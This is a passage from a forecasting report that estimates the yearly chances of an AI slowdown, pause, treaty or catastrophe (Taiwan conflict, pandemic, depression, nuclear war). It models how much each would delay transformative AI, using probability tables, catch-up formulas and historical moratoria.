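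The treaty forecasts have to be reduced substantially to estimate the chance of a slowdown, because many treaties that "control or monitor" AI would not slow it. If between a quarter and a half of them would, the chance of an agreement that slows AI is about 1–3% a year. In 2026 the two governments were in contact more often but also made their opposition to a slowdown explicit, so there is no clear reason to raise or lower this range. If between a tenth and a third of the agreements that slow AI amounted to a verified global halt, the chance of such a halt would be 0.1–1% a year.

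| Event | Chance per year | Judgment that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company halts some training for safety reasons | 60–90% | 2026 was a typical year |
| Leading companies agree on a slowdown of six months or more | 2–18% | How strict a limit they would accept |
| The US government imposes a slowdown of that size | 2–8% | Whether officials would act after an incident |
| The United States and China agree to limit the pace | 1–3% | What share of AI treaties would limit speed |
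| A verified global halt | 0.1–1% | What share of those agreements would be a halt |

The chances in this table should not simply be added together, because a global halt is already included in the row above it, and a government that backed a slowdown would also make an agreement among companies easier. Excluding single-company halts, the chance of at least one event lies between the largest figure and the sum of the figures. These bounds are 2–5% using the low end of each range and 18–29% using the high end, which gives the overall range of roughly 3–25%.

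Starting from incidents instead gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack, a 25% chance that a substantial slowdown follows one, and a 4% chance of a slowdown in a year without one. The total is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 10%. Someone who thinks such an incident has only a 10% chance, with a 10% chance of a slowdown afterwards and 2% otherwise, gets 3%. All of these inputs are guesses, but they show that much of the disagreement may be about future accidents rather than about politics. (Accidents may also be more frequent when AI progresses quickly, which would make slowdowns likelier in exactly those futures.)

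If the chance of a substantial slowdown is 10% a year from 2027 through 2029, the chance of one by the end of 2029 is 27%. An annual chance of 3% gives 9%, and 25% gives 58%. A forecaster can also vary the annual chance. With 8% in 2027 and 2028, while Trump is in office, and 14% in 2029, the three-year total is still 27%, but less of it falls in the early years, which matter most for a milestone that may arrive in 2027.

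The estimates should change as the obstacles do. If Congress passed an antitrust exemption, for example, the middle estimate for the second step might rise from 55% to 90%, which would raise the chance of a joint slowdown from 8% to 13% a year. If several companies had signed a published limit on training, the increase should be much larger, because the first step would then be certain.

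## How much time would a pause or slowdown add?

A pause usually delays transformative AI by less than its length, because research and chip production can continue during the pause and companies can catch up afterwards. A slowdown in the United States alone would probably delay it by about a year at most. An agreement that also bound China could delay it by a few months to about ten years, depending mainly on how long the agreement held.

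The nominal delay is the length of the pause. The net delay is how much later the milestone arrives than it would have at full speed, and forecasters need this number for the mixture calculation.

### What stops and what continues

Most proposals would halt the training of large new models but let other work continue. OpenAI delayed one model when it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. But if researchers keep designing the next model and suppliers keep delivering chips during a pause, that next model may not be late.

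| What stops | What can continue | Effect on the arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Research, small experiments, chip deliveries | A delay shorter than the halt |
| Production of training chips | Training on existing chips | Little delay at first, more each year |
| Research | Use of existing models, secret or foreign research | Close to the full length, if anyone can enforce it |
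| Public release | Training and research inside companies | Capabilities arrive on time, but their economic effects come later |

Companies could still make some progress during a strict halt. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests enforcing a halt by making companies use all their chips to serve customers. The group warns that companies could generate training data in advance, and that their staff would still find cheaper ways to run models.

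### How much progress depends on chips?

The effects of computing power and better algorithms multiply. If computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the result is the same as using twelve times the computing power with the old algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, and cite a finding of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Because the two gains multiply, their shares of progress are proportional to their logarithms. Using the midpoint of 4.5 for compute, ln 3.5 is 1.25 and ln 4.5 is 1.50, so algorithms supplied about 45% of the progress and compute about 55%. But the 95% confidence interval for algorithms runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so their share could be from 31% to 71%.

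It would be a mistake to conclude that AI would keep 45% of its speed if the supply of chips froze, because researchers also need chips to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the computing power available for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. A long freeze on chips therefore slows progress in both computing power and algorithms.

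A ban on only large training runs would add much less time. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power goes into training runs. The rest could still be used for experiments during a ban, and the resulting improvements would be ready when training resumed.

The projected effect of OpenAI's planned spending slowdown is based on a reconstruction of the company's research computing power from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and on an assumption of steady growth after 2030. The delays are relative to a continuation of the 2019–2025 trend.

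| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long software tasks, done correctly half the time | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, half the time | 4 years |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of the time | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, half the time, if extra computing power helps less and less | 7 years |

The last row uses the slight flattening observed among the largest models. This raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so a small uncertainty about the shape of one curve affects the delay more than most political details do.

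In a version of the calculation where human researchers contribute to progress as well as chips, halving the growth of computing power slows the growth of AI's time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version assumes that OpenAI's staff grows by 60% a year. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster, so the result is reassuring only if the researchers are human. The projected slowdown also begins around 2028, too late to affect a milestone that arrives in 2027.

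### Catching up after a pause

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause. They then restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped, and the remaining work takes less time.

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much a pause or slowdown would lengthen the stretch between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, with or without a pause. Research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so from this alone it doubles once a year. Research also speeds up as models improve, and with the same chips it is ten times as fast at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. These inputs are assumptions, some borrowed from the AI Futures Project.

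In this model, a 36-month pause that starts at the Automated Coder brings TED-AI in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a net delay of 21.6 months. For a pause of P months, the arrival month T solves

2^(T/12) = 2^(P/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1

| Length of pause | Time from restart to TED-AI | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
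| 60 months | 1.0 month | 43.0 months |

In Gan's model, a one-year pause delays transformative AI by about five months. Only 18 months of work remained when the pause began, so catching up can recover at most 18 months, and a longer pause causes a delay that is a larger share of its length. The model leaves out any drop in chip purchases during the pause. Such a drop would lengthen the delay, and it seems likely if companies couldn't train with the chips.

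### Slowing the United States alone

*How to pace the US frontier* treats a complete halt as a stopgap. Its longer-term options include:

- requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- letting them use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- capping the risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors.

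The first of these leaves 5% of computing power for improving AI. Companies in Gan's model normally use 50%. Cutting that share by 90% reduces research speed by only 68%, because speed scales with the square root of computing power. TED-AI then arrives in month 33 instead of month 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of computing power would. In that case TED-AI arrives in month 28, so the net delay falls from 15 months to 10.

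Competition from China limits how long the United States would sustain a pause or slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. The group concludes that a domestic slowdown can add about a year at most, while international agreements could add years and perhaps decades.

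The one-year limit is more political than technical. In Gan's model, the follower overtakes a halted leader after 12 months, but then advances slowly because it has nobody to copy. Even after a three-year pause, the leader still reaches TED-AI first. A pause that long would therefore delay TED-AI, but few American presidents would keep it in place once China took the lead.

### Plan A: ten more years, for one milestone

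The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan for governments, called Plan A, rather than predicting what they will do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries let AI improve under inspection until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years to work on making it safe.

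Plan A's ten-year delay applies only to superintelligence. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that broadly supports the plan, American output in the scenario grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. AI with these effects easily qualifies as transformative, so adding ten years to a forecast date for transformative AI because of Plan A would be far too much.

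The plan also lets computing power grow by up to fourfold a year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much this would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Computing power rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year from 2030 would therefore run 25 times faster in 2033, taking two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day. If the deal failed at the start of 2033, three years of restraint would have delayed superintelligence by about two years.

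Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. That would preserve the delay, since the cheat would have to rebuild. But Forethought doubts that either government would do this, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The review replies that an explosion need not run at its maximum speed, because people and AI systems would have some say in how fast it goes. This is fair, but a government that has just caught its rival cheating seems unlikely to choose to go slower.

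Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives other reasons why the deal can't last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms also limit how long the deal can last, because inspectors can't enforce it once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI.

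### The hardwired pause

Another way to prevent catching up is to stop making chips that can train new models. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at the University of California, Berkeley, set out this idea in a 2026 Mint article. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run approved models but are impractical for training. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones replaced them. People could keep using AI, but companies could not stockpile training chips to race later.

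The three think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Holliday estimated "maybe 10 years" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The three argue that anyone who wanted to go well beyond today's best models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide.

The dependence on training efficiency is a serious weakness. If an evader needs 300,000 chips for a training run today and training becomes 3.5 times as efficient every year, the same run would need about 570 chips after five years and about one after ten. The pause would presumably slow that trend considerably, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. If training became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the evader would still need about 5,200 chips after a decade, and inspectors would have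 some chance of finding them.

Commenters on the Plan A announcement disagreed about how much time restricting computing power would add. One thought that heavy restrictions alone would in many cases add 15 to 30 years, even if research continued. Another expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. A third replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, controlling chips would also limit most of the research.

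A hardwired pause would also start slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that suitable inference-only chips are one to four years away, and says people could probably repurpose some current ones for training easily. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down chip factories would be quicker to verify, since satellite images and electricity use would show it. But companies would still have their existing chips, so a milestone due in 2027 or 2028 would probably arrive on time unless governments also halted training directly.

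### How long would an agreement hold?

Gan also asks how long two rival countries would both prefer to keep a pause. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond, and 1.0 if they race openly. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, they race. Cheating is no longer the better choice once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

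Inspectors have to discover a secret programme before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does. Because chips accumulate, it takes only 8.6 months if the programme starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspections must therefore find cheating faster as the pause continues, which makes them more expensive. With Gan's figures, they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

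| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | They would never start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | They would never start |

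If a planned three-year pause breaks down in month 18.9 and both countries resume at full speed, the catch-up formula gives a net delay of about 9 months instead of 22.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and does not offer 18.9 months as a prediction of how long a treaty would last. The result also requires that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. If only reaching TED-AI first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader would still get there first. The general result, that a pause becomes harder to keep if it lets chips accumulate, is more believable than the specific date. Plan A's pause would have to last five years.

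Past moratoria suggest similar lengths.

| Moratorium | Start and end | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest recombinant DNA experiments (splicing genes from different organisms) | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Other genetic research |
| Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | November 1958 to September 1961 | 2 years 10 months | Weapons design and production; French tests from 1960 |
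| US government funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | Exempted projects; privately funded and foreign work |

The DNA moratorium ended when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules to replace it, and the funding pause ended when officials introduced a new review process. The nuclear moratorium was followed by a burst of catch-up testing. The Soviet Union resumed tests on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built.

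Judging only by three famous cases, a forecaster might expect a pause in AI to last one to three years, but three cases are few and AI differs from all of them. The two biological pauses covered narrow kinds of experiment with little money at stake. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Instruments could detect most nuclear tests from far away, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

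Arms control treaties have varied more in how long they lasted. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These agreements restricted activities without ending them, so they resemble Plan A's speed limits more than a halt.

### From a two-year halt to a net delay

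Suppose a milestone is four years away at full speed, with half of the progress coming from computing power and half from algorithms. Suppose also that governments halt large training runs for two years, starting today. Researchers continue at 40% of their usual speed because they can't test ideas at full scale. Companies keep buying chips, but computing power grows at half its usual rate.

During the two-year halt, research contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 years' worth of full-speed progress, and the accumulated chips contribute 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Companies can use both once training resumes, so they lose 1.1 years of progress rather than 2, and the milestone arrives after 5.1 years instead of 4.

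| Assumption | Net delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing continues during the halt | 2.0 years |
| Research continues at 40% speed | 1.6 years |
| Computing power also grows at half its usual rate | 1.1 years |
| As above, but the agreement collapses after one year | 0.55 years |
| As above with the full two years, followed by a race at 1.25 times normal speed | 0.5 years |

In the last row, the 3.1 years of work left after the halt take only 2.5 years because of the race. If the race ran at 1.55 times normal speed, the milestone would arrive after four years, the same as with no halt. A forecaster who expects a pause to end in a race should therefore consider the race as carefully as the pause.

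A halt can delay a nearer milestone more than a distant one. If companies had only six months of work left when a two-year halt began, they could not finish until it ended, so the net delay would be at least a year and a half.

For the illustrative forecast with a four-year median, a 30% chance of this halt moves the median about 0.4 years later. Counting the full two years as the delay would have moved it 0.7 years later.

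## How likely is a war, pandemic or depression to cause a delay?

Each year there is roughly a 5% chance that a war, pandemic, depression or investment collapse will begin and delay transformative AI by six months or more. About two-thirds of that chance comes from risks to Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the chips AI needs. The 5% figure applies to a milestone several years away. Hardly any catastrophe short of a nuclear war would much delay a milestone due in 2027, because companies can keep using the chips they already own.

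For each catastrophe, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that it happens before the milestone arrives and the chance that it would then cause a delay. People often confuse the two. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet AI progressed quickly throughout the pandemic, so the chance of a pandemic is much higher than the chance of a pandemic that delays AI.

### A chain of ten probabilities

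The most explicit estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They define it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already widely used.

They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Five are technical: inventing the algorithms (60%), getting AI to learn faster than people (40%), bringing running costs below $25 an hour (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%) and producing enough chips and power (46%). These five multiply to 1.06%. The other five are the chances of avoiding what they call derailments.

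| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Cheap thinking machines would threaten jobs and national security, so governments may act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | An early AGI may warn people to slow down, or slow progress itself |
| War | 70% | A 40% chance of a severe war, and a 75% chance that it pushes the milestone past 2042 |
| Pandemic | 90% | A 5% chance of a long enough delay from a natural pandemic, and 5% from an engineered one |
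| Depression | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause a long enough delay |

The chance of avoiding all five is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 37.7%, and 37.7% of 1.06% is 0.4%.

The derailments therefore explain little of the result. They divide the answer by 2.7, while the technical steps divide it by 94. Without any derailments the chance would be 1.1%, and without the three catastrophes it would be 0.7%. But the same derailments matter a great deal to someone who is optimistic about the technology, because they would cut a 90% technical forecast to 34%. (A forecaster who has already allowed for a coordinated slowdown should leave out the regulation factor.)

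The technical estimates are now mostly out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly speed up its own development, but METR's November estimate suggests that it now does. They also thought it might be "monumentally difficult" to concentrate 10 to 100 gigawatts of power on training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current efforts are likely to support training runs of about 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. No AI has reached their milestone, and one that automates research in 2027 would still need cheap robots to do so, but few people would now give the technical steps a chance as low as 1%.

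The derailment estimates have held up better, but they need adjusting if the milestone is expected sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it late in their twenty-year period, if at all, which left many years for a disaster to happen first. They advised anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce their derailment odds substantially. They pointed out that if five kinds of event each happen about once a century, the chance of at least one in twenty years is about 63%. Over three years, the chance is only 14%.

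### Is multiplying the steps a mistake?

Critics accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the multiple-stage fallacy, which means splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate-sounding probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. The product is too low if the steps tend to succeed together, or if there are ways around some of them. One critic compared this to estimating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average, because each number has an even chance of being above average. The chance is actually one half, because a high number can make up for a low one.

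Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection, and illustrated it with Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver treated the race as six stages with a 50% chance each, but a candidate who has survived five stages should have much better than even odds in the sixth. They replied that their own probabilities take earlier successes into account. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. The same chain of probabilities gives 41% for 2100, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number. In that version, the chance of avoiding every derailment rises from 38% to 72%, because even a delay of decades would leave time for the milestone to arrive before 2100.

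This answers the complaint about conditional probabilities but not the one about other routes. Another critic proposed adding "rerailments", extreme events that put AI back on track: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, or an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of being enough on its own, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. One of the two authors conceded that they had not given such scenarios any explicit probability and that it was "very reasonable" to do so.

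The same critic argued that Taiwan would matter far less once chip production had expanded enough for AGI. The forecasters called this a great criticism and said their odds might rely too much on where chips were made at the time. The objection is strong for 2043 but weaker for a milestone in the next few years, because Taiwan's TSMC still made all of Nvidia's graphics chips, including its AI chips, in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*.

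The critic also thought heavy regulation was less likely in a world where the technical steps had succeeded, since regulation would have slowed them. The critic added that if those steps finished just before 2043, almost no time would remain for a derailment, and that some of the reasoning assumes AGI already exists, such as the claim that AGI makes engineered pandemics more likely. One of the two forecasters replied that AGI would probably exist well before the cheap, widely used kind they were forecasting, and that the steps need not have happened yet. The derailment odds apply to a world that would reach the milestone if nothing derailed it, so they include a law or a war that stops the technical work halfway. After this reply, the critic no longer necessarily disagreed with the estimate for regulation, but still disagreed with the one for war.

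The clarified version is the right one for adjusting a forecast, because it amounts to the competing-risks calculation described earlier.

### How long before a chip shortage matters?

A war over Taiwan could stop deliveries of new chips within days, but data centres elsewhere would keep running. The shortage would grow gradually as companies fell further behind the computing power they would otherwise have had.

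Suppose computing power normally grows by 10% a month, and the speed of research grows with its square root. If deliveries stop completely, research keeps its current speed instead of accelerating, and a milestone due in month T arrives in month

(1.1^(T/2) − 1) / (½ × ln 1.1)

The table compares this with a partial shortage, in which computing power grows by 5% a month.

| Time to the milestone at full speed | Delay with no new chips | Delay with growth of 5% a month |
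|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | Less than 1 month |
| 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 60 months | 13 months |

A complete stop has to begin about 14 months before the milestone to delay it by even six months. The delay then grows quickly, because the lost growth compounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time to build a chip plant at three to five years. The five-year figure in the last row is an upper limit, since other plants would open in the meantime.

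The leading company could also buy or rent chips from others. The same report cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Doubling its share would make up for about seven months without deliveries. But chips wear out, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume they last five years.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran was a partial test of whether a war would cause a delay. It blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export oil, gas and helium. Chipmakers need helium, a by-product of gas processing, and CBS News' *It's not just oil* warned that a shortage could cause them problems. Taiwan looked especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Taiwan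 also imports about 97% of its energy and had only 11 days of gas in reserve.

Chipmakers kept producing AI chips nonetheless. In July, about five months after the war began, TSMC raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from more than 30% to slightly above 40%, according to S&P Global (2026). It also planned to invest $60–64 billion, well above analysts' expectations. One possible reason production continued is that chipmakers short of helium would put profitable AI chips first and cut back on others, as an economist quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested in March. Phone and car makers would therefore probably run short of chips before AI developers did.

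In October, helium was still in severe shortage and still threatened chip production, according to VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026). A blockade of Taiwan itself would be more severe than this episode, because it would stop chips from leaving as well as fuel from arriving.

### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

Published forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan imply a chance of about 3% to 10% a year, with the highest for the next few years. In mid-2025, Metaculus users answering *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) gave a 20% chance before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. By that autumn, they had lowered the first forecast to 15%. In McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa*, Joel McGuire, an amateur forecaster with a good record on Metaculus, cites a community forecast of 37% within ten years, but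 his own estimate is 25%.

Prediction market prices are harder to interpret. Polymarket's price for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during 2026 was 13% in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026), and 7% in May, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). The shorter time remaining can explain most of that fall, since a 13% chance over twelve months is equivalent to about 9% over eight. TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reported a June price of 15.5% for an invasion by the end of 2027, which implies about 10% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that prices for unlikely events can be off by as much as five percentage points a year, because traders can earn interest elsewhere rather than tie up money correcting them.

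People who follow the Chinese military see less danger in the near future. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, partly because anti-corruption purges have set back China's preparations. They also think China is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election and may consider force if the ruling party wins again. In March, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) judged an attack unlikely while only two men ran China's top military command, though it added that Xi might have dismissed his leading general for opposing an early attack. A reasonable estimate is 1–2% for 2027, well below the market price, and 3–5% a year after that, roughly in line with the ten-year forecasts.

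AI progress may raise the risk of war. Lawfare argues that if Chinese leaders conclude the United States is close to a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow US progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same reasoning to raise their estimate of the probability of a severe war to 40%.

A blockade is more likely than an invasion. On Metaculus, 86 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, or roughly 12% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recorded a forecast of 45% before 2035 in May 2023, so the forecast rose 25 percentage points in about two years. A rate of 12% a year seems high for something that has never happened, and some of those blockades would be the start of an invasion. About 5% a year seems reasonable for a blockade without an invasion.

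Losing Taiwan's factories would hurt AI companies because chips are what they lack most. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage was of chips, not power. The factories would probably stop working even if China captured them intact. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman in 2022, explained that they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that workers might refuse to come in, that any side might sabotage the plants, and that sanctions would disrupt trade even after a bloodless takeover.

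Production would then move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought in 2023 that Samsung was only about one generation of technology behind TSMC and Intel about two, so the move would delay transformative AI but not prevent it. But those plants have little spare capacity, and moving a chip design to a new factory takes years. For a milestone three years away, a delay of one to five years is plausible. A blockade of a few weeks would cause almost no delay, because companies could make up the missing deliveries before they fell far behind, but a year-long blockade could cause a delay of many months.

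### Nuclear war

The chance of a nuclear war large enough to stop AI development is probably between 0.05% and 0.5% a year. McGuire cites forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected in 2023. People with excellent forecasting records gave a 4% chance that a nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity before 2100, and subject experts gave 8%, which works out at 0.05% to 0.1% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a lower threshold, estimating a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043, or about 0.5% a year. They thought 70% of such wars would delay the milestone past 2042.

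An invasion of Taiwan could also lead to nuclear war. McGuire estimates a 0.9% chance of this over ten years by multiplying a 37% chance of an invasion by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting becomes nuclear.

How much a nuclear attack would delay AI depends on its scale. In autumn 2022, when Russia seemed to be threatening to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected included a 16% chance that it would do so within a year. It did not, and a single explosion in Ukraine might have had no effect on AI. But a war that reached American cities would destroy data centres and power stations and kill many of the researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Installed chips would provide no protection against a delay, because the war could destroy them too. The delay could last decades or be permanent.

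### A severe pandemic

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which killed around 1% of humanity or more, at about 1% a year. They relied on a 2021 paper on the history of epidemics, which also implies a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, or 33% within twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table mistakenly gives the twenty-year figure as 66.8%, which is the chance of avoiding such a pandemic. The forecasts from Karger and colleagues for a pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2100 are much lower, at 1.8% from experts and 3.8% from skilled forecasters, or at most 0.05% a year.

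Most severe pandemics would probably not delay AI for long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 18% chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of 1918 within twenty years, but only a 5% chance that one pushes the milestone past 2042. This implies that fewer than three in ten such pandemics would push it past that date. They expect vaccines, developed with the help of AI, to shorten many of them. Researchers can also work from home, and illness wouldn't affect the AI systems that now do much of the research.

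A pandemic could delay transformative AI mainly by disrupting chip factories, power stations and construction sites, where people have to be present. Closed borders and sick workers would reduce the supply of new chips, so the same lag applies as in a war, and the shortage might outlast the pandemic. A delay of six months to two years is plausible. An engineered pandemic could be far worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI makes one more likely, although a pandemic caused by AI isn't an unrelated catastrophe.

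### A depression or a collapse in investment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count one depression in about 200 years that clearly slowed American technology, which gives a 0.5% chance a year, though a single case is very weak evidence for a yearly rate. US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. But people kept inventing things throughout the 1930s, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that only half of depressions would delay AI past their deadline.

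AI investment could also collapse without a general depression, for instance if investors stopped believing that data centres would pay for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats future investment as a major reason why AI's capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. It estimates that by 2030 chip production could support training with 100,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while current trends require only 10,000 times. This tenfold margin makes a shortage of money more likely than a shortage of chips.

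No good forecast of such a collapse exists, so a 4% yearly chance is a guess, and the orders behind TSMC's July results show no sign of one. A collapse would gradually slow growth in computing power rather than stop it, as in the last column of the table above. A bankrupt company's chips would pass to its creditors or rivals, who would presumably keep using them, and some factories already under construction would still open. If investment recovered within a year or two, the delay might be only a few months, but a long slump could cause a delay of three years.

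### Could a war speed AI up?

War can also bring transformative AI closer, because governments at war spend heavily on technology that might help them win. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War. McGuire expects that a war over Taiwan would create strong incentives to fast-track AI, and the critic who proposed rerailments had a similar race in mind.

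A government could pool the chips of rival companies, give data centres priority for electricity and suspend planning rules, none of which companies can do. If the leading company owns a quarter of the world's AI chips and the government raises its share to half, its computing power doubles, an increase that would normally take about seven months. But the government might instead take chips away from research and use them for weapons, intelligence and logistics, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect.

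Extra money is less useful if there are no chips to buy, so a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would probably cause a delay. The exception is a milestone so close that existing chips are enough to reach it, which the state's help could bring forward before the shortage mattered. A war that spared the factories, or a long cold war without fighting, could also speed AI up.

### From a ten-year forecast to a chance of delay

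The formula used for the treaty forecasts turns the 37% chance of an invasion within ten years into a yearly hazard:

h = 1 − (1 − 0.37)^(1/10) = 4.5% a year

If the chance of an invasion by China within ten years is 37%, the chance within four years is 1 − 0.63^(4/10), or 17%. For a milestone with a technical median four years away, only an invasion in the first 34 months could cause a delay of six months or more. The chance of an invasion in that time is 12%. If three-quarters of invasions seriously disrupt the supply of chips, the chance of a substantial delay is 9%, about a quarter of the ten-year chance of an invasion.

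The next table gives middle estimates for all the catastrophes, for a milestone several years away. The second column is largely a judgment.

| Event | Chance per year | Chance that it causes a delay of six months or more | Product | Plausible length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | 3% | 75% | 2.25% | 1–5 years |
| Blockade without an invasion | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | A few months to 2 years |
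| Nuclear war between great powers | 0.2% | Nearly 100% | 0.2% | 10 years or more |
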